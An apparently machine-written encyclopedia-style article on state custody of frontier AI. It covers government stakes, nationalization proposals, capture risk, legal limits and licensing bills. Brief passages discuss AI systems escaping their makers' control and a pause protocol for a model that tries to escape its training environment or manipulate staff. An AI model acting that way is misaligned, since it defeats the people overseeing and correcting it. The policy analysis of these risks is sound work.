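# State Custody of Advanced AI: Safety Proposal and Capture Risk

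## What state custody of AI means

Under state custody of AI, a national government has effective power to decide who may train, hold, use or release the most capable AI models. A government can get that power by buying or seizing a developer, running its own laboratory, requiring permission before a release, or controlling the machines on which models run. Private companies now build the leading models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. Supporters of state custody argue that firms racing one another should not be trusted with systems that could soon carry out large cyberattacks, help someone design a pathogen, or escape their makers' control. Critics answer that officials may be no more careful than companies and may be steered by the industry, and that rulers could turn such systems against their own citizens. Others would give custody to a body that neither serving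 politicians nor AI companies can dismiss at will, or to an international organisation that answers to several states.

The argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far. Much of it is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. "Custody" is broader than "ownership", which matters because the legal owner of a model is often not the one who decides what happens to it.

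### What a government can hold

Power over a frontier model can come from controlling its weights, the compute it needs, or the decision to release it, or from owning shares in the company that made it.

Model weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that most customers never receive a copy. They send requests over the internet, and the weights stay on the company's servers. If a government restricted only the export of weights, it would therefore hardly affect ordinary users and would mostly affect the developer's own foreign staff.

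Compute is the specialised chips and data centers that train and run models. Weights are useless without it, and developers often rent it. Amazon, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. According to press reports, Amazon alerted US officials in June 2026 to a way around the safeguards on an Anthropic model. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that month in The Cairo Review, treats the episode as a sign that the few companies with very large data centers may become regulators of a sort, alongside governments and developers.

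The release decision settles whether a model may be released, who may use it and on what conditions. In late June 2026 the US Commerce Department let Anthropic supply its Mythos 5 model to a list of organisations the government had chosen. In the department's letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Secretary called them "certain trusted partners".

Shares bring a claim on profits and usually some votes, but the terms vary widely. In August 2025 the US government took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, the government got 433.3 million shares for $8.9 billion but no board seat or right to information, and it agreed to vote with the board on nearly everything. OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) notes a precedent from the 2008 financial crisis, when Washington acquired roughly 60 percent of General Motors for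 nearly $50 billion. An owner with a stake that large can normally replace the directors. Fortune (2025) described two more arrangements. The government holds a "golden share" in US Steel, a special share that lets it veto certain company decisions. It also gets a cut of some sales revenue from the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, an arrangement that involves no shares.

So a government can own part of a company without controlling any of its decisions, and it can control major decisions without owning a share. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s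 Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government held no share in Anthropic at any point during this episode.

Even the Intel stake is less simple than its terms suggest. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises WIRED's reporting on court documents from a shareholder lawsuit. They include Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." According to a summary for the directors, he accepted that they could refuse but said that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. The government's leverage was grants that Intel had won but not yet received. Intel's lawyers maintain that the board did negotiate and got better terms, including immediate payment, and a court is due to hear the case on December 10, 2026. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration’s dealing in companies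 is on shaky ground*, counts about 30 government deals with companies under the same administration. A government that pays grants, signs contracts and issues permits has influence over a firm even if it owns none of it, so share ownership is a poor guide to custody.

### The ladder of control

The forms of control run from light to heavy, and a ladder is a convenient picture of them.

| Rung | What the government gains | What the developer keeps |
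|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Knowledge of large training runs, test results and data centers | Every decision |
| Pre-release testing | An early look at the model and time to prepare | The decision to release |
| Licensing | A veto over training or release | Daily operation, and use within the license |
| Directed use | A say in what the model does and whom it serves first | Ownership and profits |
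| Equity | Income, plus any votes or vetoes in the contract | Whatever the contract leaves it |
| Full takeover | Ownership, operation and release | Nothing |

The United States reached the lowest level of state control in 2023, when President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters. Licensing forbids developers to train or release a model without government permission. Directed use includes priority access for the military and classified versions of a model. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over directed use in early 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

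The fullest form of state custody is nationalization: the transfer of a company, or control of it, from private owners to the state. Since 2024 some writers on AI policy have argued that a sudden takeover, on the model of the wartime atomic bomb project, is unlikely in the United States. Frontier developers are very expensive, and several belong to some of the world's largest corporations, so a seizure would bring years of litigation and might destroy the lead it was meant to protect. These writers instead expect *soft nationalization*, in which government control grows through contracts, security rules, export controls and similar means, with a full takeover as a last resort. This forecast depends on officials continuing to regard AI as a valuable industry. If they came to see it as a threat to the state's survival, they would probably not let lawsuits or share prices delay a takeover for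 long.

The term "soft nationalization" can also be applied too broadly. Drug makers need a license for every medicine they sell, but the pharmaceutical industry is not usually called nationalized. A single testing rule or government contract is ordinary regulation. The term is useful when many such controls over the same few companies together let the government decide the questions it cares about.

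The Cairo Review article divides the process into stages. The first is visibility, through reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of computing clusters. The second is conditional permission, which gives officials a say over some deployments and any release of weights. The third is operational integration, with secure facilities for selected models, classified development and government direction of computing capacity. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if these stages disappoint the government or a crisis occurs. The article names four events that could speed up the process in the United States: a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn of too late, military dependence on frontier models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. It concludes that, as of mid-2026, soft nationalization in the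 United States is "already underway" and formal nationalization is not close.

Four cases illustrate the rungs. The government's passive stake in Intel is legally equity, but it gives the government less than a reporting duty would because it carries no right to information. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order of June 2, provides for voluntary pre-release testing, in which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order expressly rules out reading this as authority for mandatory licensing. The forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order was in effect licensing for a single company, because Rozenshtein thinks the instrument was most likely a letter under export control law, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without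 public consultation. A government laboratory, where public employees train models on public machines, is the top rung.

The rungs overlap, however. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued in August 2026 that the withdrawal had turned the voluntary framework into "de facto licensing". That is plausible, since a developer that has just watched a competitor lose its two best products will think hard before declining a request for early access. Equity does not belong to a single rung either, because a government can buy shares at any level of control. And in China the state has gained a lot of control with little need for formal ownership. The Cairo Review article calls the Chinese approach "state steering", in which the state uses registration rules for models, public procurement, allocation of compute and informal instruction to shape what private developers do, while the firms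 keep the commercial incentives that made them good at it.

### Two kinds of capture

One way a custodian can fall under the wrong influence is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the public power meant to oversee it toward the industry's own interest. In the classic statement of the idea, the economist George Stigler concluded in 1971 that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) applies the idea to technology companies. A rule that shuts out competitors is worth a great deal to a few large firms and costs each member of the public very little, so the firms lobby while the public does not. Regulators also tend to lack their own expertise and turn to the industry for it.

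Almost any safety proposal from a leading developer meets this kind of suspicion. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a legal power to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. Such an accusation may be right in a given case, but a rule is not bad just because it suits a large company. Evidence of capture has to come from how the rule was made and whom it spares.

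Political capture occurs when office-holders use public power over AI for their own or their faction's ends. Dickinson treats selective enforcement, in which officials go after some firms and leave others alone, as a separate danger from industry influence. The civil-liberties group EFF alleged such a case in a court brief, calling the Pentagon's sanctions against Anthropic retaliation for the company's refusal to permit certain military uses. A court has blocked the sanctions for now. The administration defended the later order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reluctant response to a serious security flaw.

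Safeguards against capture by industry can make capture by politicians easier, and vice versa. A legislature that fears AI companies will dominate their regulator might bar industry staff from the agency, let a minister overrule it, and allow decisions based on secret evidence so that lobbyists cannot challenge the details. Each step also makes it easier for a minister to punish a company that has refused a favor. A legislature that fears the minister instead might give the agency's heads fixed terms, require published reasons for decisions, and let companies appeal to the courts. But rich companies are good at appeals, and an agency that no elected official can correct may gradually side with the companies because nobody else still talks to it.

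Published standards make favoritism easier to spot, whether it benefits a company or a president, and an outside assessor with secure funding is harder for either to pressure. Amodei's proposal includes similar safeguards, tying the power to block a model to third-party assessment and asking for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions." In the same essay, Amodei observed that governments have grave powers that they should usually avoid using hastily. The executive order of June 2 is less open, using a classified process to judge which models are dangerous enough to be covered. Secrecy may keep useful details from hostile hackers, but it leaves outsiders little way to check whether officials treat all developers alike.

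### Three kinds of risk

"Safety" covers several dangers, and a change of custodian may reduce some while increasing others. Accident risk is the chance of serious harm that nobody intended, including loss of control of an AI system. Misuse by outsiders is deliberate harm by people not supposed to have the dangerous capability, such as a criminal who gets around a model's safeguards or a foreign spy who steals the weights. Misuse by the custodian is deliberate harm by whoever lawfully controls the model.

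Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, drew a similar division. Gizmodo reported that its headings include "autonomy risks," "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power." Quartz sorted the same dangers by whether the AI itself, individuals or states do the harm. For questions of custody, the category of states needs adjusting, because a company with sole charge of a very powerful model is also a custodian and could abuse it, while a foreign government trying to steal the model is an outsider. Moving a model from a company to a state changes who the custodian is and how many others can resist, but the custodian could still abuse the model.

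A measure that reduces one risk can increase another. If a government moved all frontier weights into one guarded facility, they might be harder to steal, but fewer people would be in a position to refuse an unlawful order. If developers published their weights, no ruler could monopolise the models, but every criminal could have a copy. Rozenshtein gives the less obvious example of a ban on foreign access to weights, meant to keep them from adversaries, which could lock out some of the researchers a company needs to fix the flaws that worried the government in the first place. A measure meant to prevent misuse by outsiders would then raise the risk of accidents.

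### Where the positions part

People who have thought about state custody disagree on four questions. The first is whether a government would run frontier models more safely than a company does. A government has no rival to beat to market, but it has secrecy and military deadlines of its own. The second is whether state control would ease competition between firms and protect the weights better from theft, or turn a commercial race into one between armed states. The third is whether AI companies would end up steering whatever body supervised them, and whether that would get worse as government and industry grew closer. The fourth is what rulers would do with the models, and who could still stop them.

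## The case for government-run or government-owned AI developers

There are two arguments for the strongest form of state control, in which the state owns or runs AI developers. Some writers on national security want a government project because they expect AGI to decide wars. Writers on the left want public ownership because they think that the profit motive makes AI dangerous and that the public has a claim on the income from AI. The two arguments rest on partly conflicting premises and lead to quite different institutions.

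### AGI as a weapon

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the security argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He started from a forecast that AGI was plausible by 2027, based on trends in computing power and algorithms. He thought copies of it could then do AI research around the clock, which might make a decade of progress in about a year and produce systems far more capable than any person.

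The next premise is that such systems would decide wars. Aschenbrenner expected them to yield new weapons, overwhelming cyberattacks and possibly a way to disable an opponent's nuclear forces, so that a fairly short lead could settle a conflict. He then argued that companies cannot protect such systems, because the AI laboratories guarded their secrets about as well as an ordinary startup, and Chinese intelligence could take the weights and the main research ideas if it tried. His last premise is that a weapon of this kind needs a chain of command, which a state has and a startup lacks, and that no country should leave it to an unelected chief executive. He concluded that some kind of government AGI project should exist, and that one would by 2027 or 2028.

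Aschenbrenner expected the laboratories and the big cloud companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, not through military seizure. The arrangement would resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and private firms would go on selling civilian products.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security side of relations with China, soon recommended something similar. In November 2024 it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The Commission too proposed to work mostly through contracts, with multiyear funding for AI, cloud and data-center companies and the highest defense priority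 rating for the supplies they need.

Support for these premises is uneven. Hastings-Woodhouse supports the premise about theft by citing a finding by the research organisation RAND that companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined state without government help. But the government could help without owning the companies, as it already does when it protects secrets inside privately owned defense plants. Nobody can test the premise about decisive military advantage in advance. The case for state control depends mostly on the premise about command, but that premise may also count against it, because if AGI is too powerful for any chief executive to hold, it may be too powerful for a president as well. Aschenbrenner answered that the American constitution and the military chain of command have a long record of restraining the people in charge, while an AI company has nothing comparable.

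### AI as public property

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders gives two reasons why the public should get both money and votes. First, he argues that the public has a claim on the wealth from AI because companies built their models from the books, songs, code and conversations of millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. Second, he argues that AI will change everyone's working life and may one day act outside human control, yet a few billionaires now make the decisions with almost no democratic input.

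In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders offer a further argument that profit drives the danger. They recall that people who feared corporate AI development founded both companies. Each founding team promised to be the exception, but Schneier and Sanders argue that both gave in to the same market incentives. If good intentions failed twice, the fault lies in the form of the company, and better founders would not help.

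They want the government to take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon the companies, which they think is quite possible because models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with free ones that are only slightly behind. The government would then split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory supervised by Congress. The data centers would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated prices, as with water and electricity. Staff would earn civil-service pay. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

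The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, attaches no such condition. In a late-October column for the news outlet Zeteo, which he republished in November, he argued that outsiders cannot tell whether AI researchers who warn of extinction are sincere or are inflating share prices. He thinks the companies are either building an extinction machine or committing fraud, and that in neither case should they keep the technology. When readers took the column for a bailout plan, he replied that the owners of "a weapon of mass destruction" should get nothing for it. He calls this a matter of sovereignty, which brings him close to Aschenbrenner's position.

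Schneier and Sanders are much further from Aschenbrenner. They call AGI a fanciful goal and want public laboratories to stop chasing it and work on useful products. A security project exists to reach AGI first, so one institution could not serve both aims.

There is decent evidence that competition makes AI developers less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. But that harm comes from rivalry, and taking over two failed companies would leave them competing with Google and any other surviving developers. Researchers unhappy with government pay could also leave for any private laboratory that still paid more, a problem the proposal partly concedes.

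The data premise is weaker as an argument about control. *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on *The Volokh Conspiracy*, a blog written mostly by law professors, objects that every house, car and book also draws on knowledge that other people built up. If that justified seizure, the state could seize nearly anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the law professors who first proposed the senator's tax, have a reply in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*. They say that the companies copied particular people's work, often without consent, and that the models would be worthless without it. That is a good reason to pay those people, but it is harder to see why it should give the government a vote on when a model is safe to release. To justify that vote, the senator has to rely on his premise about power.

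### A government project with brakes

Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed specialists in AI safety and governance and designed seven features to make a single government AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should build one. Some of the features only give the government more information or more options, while others work only if officials accept limits on their own power.

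| Feature | What it would do | Must the government bind itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular risk reports, an emergency channel to the top, a protected route for dissent | For the reports, no; for dissenters' protection, yes |
| Pause protocols | Set danger thresholds and let staff stop a training run | Yes |
| Board oversight | Give technical experts a binding vote on training and using new models | Yes |
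| Audit and risk monitoring | Inspect the safety work and separately estimate the chance of catastrophe | Partly, since inspectors need powers that managers cannot withdraw |
| Geopolitics division | Track rivals' progress and plan for crises | No |
| Verification project | Develop ways to check that countries obey a future AI agreement | No, until a treaty is signed |
| Automated research plan | Cap how far AI may speed up AI research and what authority it gets | Yes |

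The pause protocol borrows from Toyota's factories, where anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production. A junior engineer who believed that a model was trying to escape its training environment, for example, could halt the run immediately through a single point of contact. That contact would not interact with the model during the duty period, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer's side would have to justify the halt in a report to the compliance and risk teams. If those teams found the concern credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. Longer pauses would need higher-level approval. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that a saboteur could abuse the rule, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

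In addition to emergency stops, the project would have to make scheduled stops before a training run, after the main phase of training, before staff use the model internally, and before anyone gives it more access or computing power. At each stop, the technical team would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

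Hastings-Woodhouse wants a civilian board of people who understand catastrophic AI risk, with powers set by an act of Congress. Most precedents are weaker. During the Manhattan Project, the committee that advised the president on atomic policy did not include the physicists as full members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can demand access to nuclear weapons plants and require the Department of Energy to respond to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The closest model for binding power is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets rules for civilian reactors. The proposed AGI board would have authority only over technical safety and would leave diplomacy and strategic use to others, though Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the line between them is blurry.

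Under this design, the president could order a halt alone but could not restart a run alone, because the board makes the final decision to resume. A president in a hurry would have the strongest motive to get around that limit by choosing compliant board members or asking Congress to change the law. The emergency channel and the intelligence unit would remain in place even under a president who accepted no limits, but the project could still ignore whatever they reported.

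A deeper problem is that the rules conflict with the project's purpose. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, and accepts that following the rules would therefore delay AGI. That delay would be hard to accept in a program that Congress had founded for "racing to" AGI. To address this, the design keeps estimates of foreign progress away from the people building the model, since they would gain from exaggerating that progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made their own work less careful.

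One advantage is specific to a single national project, which could apply one set of stopping rules to all frontier training in the country. When several firms compete instead, the least careful can profit from its lower standards. A national project would still face foreign rivals.

### What a share of the company buys

The senator's bill would keep the companies in place but give the public part ownership of them. According to the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time tax of half their equity. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that they would pay in new shares, so a company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to the Treasury, halving existing owners' portion. The tax would apply to every class of share, including the special class with extra votes that founders often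 hold. Data-center and robotics companies would count as AI companies too. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that the tax would cover Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft, though each would first have to split off its other businesses.

A seven-member commission would vote the shares and name representatives to each company's board. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, with no more than four from one party and one seat reserved for an expert on AI safety. American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, highlights an unusual clause that would require the public's directors to pursue goals such as worker welfare and public safety even at the expense of profit, and would bar shareholders from suing them for doing so.

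Shareholder votes affect safety indirectly. Shareholders elect directors, directors choose and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive usually decides which tests to run and when a model is ready. With half the votes and half the board seats, the government could block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger or a huge new data center. It could not stop work already under way, such as a training run, if the other half of the board disagreed, because a tied vote fails. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, mentions both blocking harmful decisions and the public's ability to "slow it down." Half is enough to block decisions that need board approval, but to slow down work that managers have already begun, the government would need at least one ally among the other directors, or a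 company rule that every large training run requires a vote.

However, the dividend would give some 340 million people a reason to complain when the commissioners carried out their duty to protect public safety. At June 2026 valuations, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year, a little over $1,000 for each American. If a cautious decision by the commission cut the companies' value by a fifth, each person's payment would drop by about $200.

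President Trump's version would not force companies to transfer shares. He told reporters on June 5, 2026, that the public could become "a partner with the companies", and officials had by then held early talks about voluntary transfers (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025.

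On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had suggested that other AI companies do the same. Tom's Hardware valued the stake at about $42.6 billion. Under the senator's payout rule, it would pay each American roughly six dollars a year. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its model GPT-5.6 at the administration's request a week before the report. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* contrasted OpenAI, which did not need rescuing, with Intel, which had been struggling, and considered whether the aim was industrial policy, goodwill before a stock-market listing, or government contracts.

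A 5 percent stake would not let the government change any safety decision by voting. A shareholder with 5 percent cannot elect a director against the others' wishes, and under OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. If the government also promised to vote with the board, as it did at Intel, it could not use its 5 percent against management. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal to bring non-voting shares or a percentage of revenue, which a later administration could give back without anyone's approval.

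A passive stake could still affect safety from outside the company. The government can delay a release, and it would own part of the firm that loses money from the delay. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) noted that this would give it a vested interest in the decision. So a passive stake could lead the state to regulate the company more leniently without making it a more careful owner. A small stake with a contractual right to veto releases would be different, but nobody reported that such a right was on offer.

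Neither plan had made much progress by the summer. The Senate sent the bill to its Finance Committee the day the senator introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, showed no further action as of August. The bill had one sponsor, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. It expires with the current Congress in early January 2027. The talks with OpenAI were still very preliminary in July, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join. In June the White House had not decided what the shares would be for. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that the Commerce Secretary favored a sovereign wealth fund and the Treasury Secretary preferred to put the money into investment accounts for Americans.

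### What the law allows

A president who wanted control of an AI company now would probably use the Defense Production Act, which Ackerman calls the "lever of victory". The Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a president could use it to claim so much computing capacity for a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still belong to their shareholders but would be unable to compete.

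It is uncertain whether courts would accept this. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, that defense depends on it, and that no less drastic method would meet the need. A bigger problem for Ackerman is that the Act works through orders that the government pays for. The original version also allowed the government to requisition property, with compensation, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

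In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. It held that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to take private property, and that Truman had neither. The government admitted that it had not used the requisition procedure then in the Defense Production Act, which it considered too slow. Later cases have usually followed Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which said that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, doubtful when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has refused. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes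 and decided against it.

An executive order nationalizing an AI laboratory would face the same objection, even in a crisis, but Congress could remove it by passing a statute. Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads in December 1917 under a law that Congress had passed the year before, and Congress then guaranteed the owners an income while the government ran the railroads.

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which normally means market value. The rule would cover model weights as well as buildings, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would therefore fail in court, whatever statute it relied on. The plan by Schneier and Sanders fits the rule much better, because a company that investors have abandoned has a low market value.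 Buying OpenAI at the value implied by the July reports would cost about $850 billion.

The senator hopes to avoid compensating the owners by calling the transfer a tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax can be collected in shares, citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect one in oyster shells. The Volokh Conspiracy answers that the label is irrelevant when the government takes half of a business and says openly that it wants control. The oyster case probably settles only the narrower question of whether a tax may be paid in goods. Maryland took a tenth of the packers' empty shells and got no say in how they ran their plants. If a court ruled the transfer a taking, the government would owe the owners roughly the $7 trillion it had hoped to collect, about as much as it spends in a year.

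The Volokh Conspiracy concedes that using subsidies and regulatory threats to pressure companies into giving the government stakes, as Trump has done, is less clearly unconstitutional than confiscation, but considers it open to challenge too.

### The fear of a government AI

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, attacked public stakes in AI companies from the right in June 2026. He wrote that he could "almost support" the senator's proposal as a "stupidity tax" on chief executives who had frightened the public with talk of lost jobs. His serious objection was that government ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. He argued that conservatives who feared a central-bank digital currency should fear a central government AI more, because it could rewrite history, watch citizens and make access to services depend on approved behavior. He added that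 America would gain little from beating China if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

The objection applies fully to a centralized project, where officials would run the model themselves. It barely applies to a 5 percent nonvoting stake, but such a stake also does nothing for safety. The senator's plan falls in between. Directors with enough power to stop a dangerous release could also press for a model that flatters the government.

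Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the federal government is already involved, and that private bargains with a president are more dangerous than a statute. A statute would apply the same terms to every company, publish them, and put the shares under a bipartisan commission modeled on the Federal Reserve. They cite the order that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 as an example of what companies face without such a statute. This is a fair answer to anyone who prefers Trump's deals to the senator's bill, but a weaker one to Sacks, who could oppose both.

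American Action Forum also objects that the same commission would hold half of every large AI company and its directors would pursue the same goals in each boardroom, although antitrust law generally stops one person from sitting on the boards of competitors. The bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate how the companies compete, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this. The ban could also hinder safety efforts. If the commissioners wanted every company to pause at the same dangerous threshold, so that none gained from continuing, a company could argue that the ban prevented them from coordinating the pause.

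## The case for licensing and state control of computing power

A licensing agency could stop a training run without the directors' help, which a government that owned half of an AI company would need. Supporters of licensing want the state to have the power to refuse permission but leave everything else to companies, including ownership, hiring and engineering. Aviation works roughly this way. Private firms design and sell airliners, and a public authority decides whether the planes may carry passengers.

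The main argument is that a developer has too much at stake to judge the safety of its own product. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked Congress to have the government rather than companies set binding standards, and complained that developers had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, says more mildly that companies should "show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

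Licensing would also hold every developer in the country to the same rules, much as a single national project would. Officials who can only refuse to license a model have fewer chances to misuse it than officials who run it. The weak point is that the agency may not know enough to recognise a dangerous model, since it usually has less money and fewer specialists than the company that built it.

### The proposals in Washington

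Two earlier bills proposed similar federal oversight, but neither became law. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* of 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

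By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three more ambitious proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. In November, Targeted News Service reported, Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Maloy and two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer.

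*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system, and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

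In June, OpenAI published a rival plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The plan states that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, but it gives them no veto over any model. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, marked up the plan provision by provision in a document of the same title, asking what each part would need in order to work (Khan, 2026).

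### From trigger to appeal

A licensing system needs a rule for which models it covers. The July text of FRONTIER covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results). Duties grow with the size of the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and must publish a safety framework and hire an annual auditor. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, and must also hire an outside verifier. Because each tier requires both revenue and spending, a laboratory with billions from investors but no product would stay in the lowest tier, though the government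 could still issue an emergency order against it.

The timing of these requirements matters as much as size. MONITOR requires approval before release, while SAFE requires tests before a company uses the model internally. SAFE's design is better if models can do harm inside the laboratory. OpenAI's plan makes evaluation compulsory before public release, which would do nothing about an unreleased model that escaped during testing, although the plan also includes periodic outside reviews of internal use.

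SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies to do the testing, while FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organisations. Under FRONTIER's July text, Commerce would license these verifiers only if they were independent of the AI industry. It would revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the company had ignored it.

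Policy Gradients, the newsletter of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, favors this design because it draws on private-sector specialists and keeps detailed technical rules out of the statute. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues against Congress simply funding government testers, on the grounds that "the tests don't exist yet." But private verifiers don't have those tests either. Several verifiers might invent them faster than a single agency would, but the developer picks the verifier and may prefer a lenient one. Khan points out that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be quicker and more independent.

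The tester then needs a standard. FRONTIER's July text calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose a model promised $300 billion in benefits and carried a 1 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would pass. It would fail a standard that capped the probability of disaster at, say, one in ten thousand. Under the July text, the acceptable level of risk rises with a model's usefulness. SAFE would have the government write the safety standards instead, while the revised FRONTIER contains no binding federal standards. OpenAI's plan relies on the phrase "severe risk" without defining it. Khan recalls that in 2022 Congress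 passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and that four years later "reportable incident" still had no settled definition.

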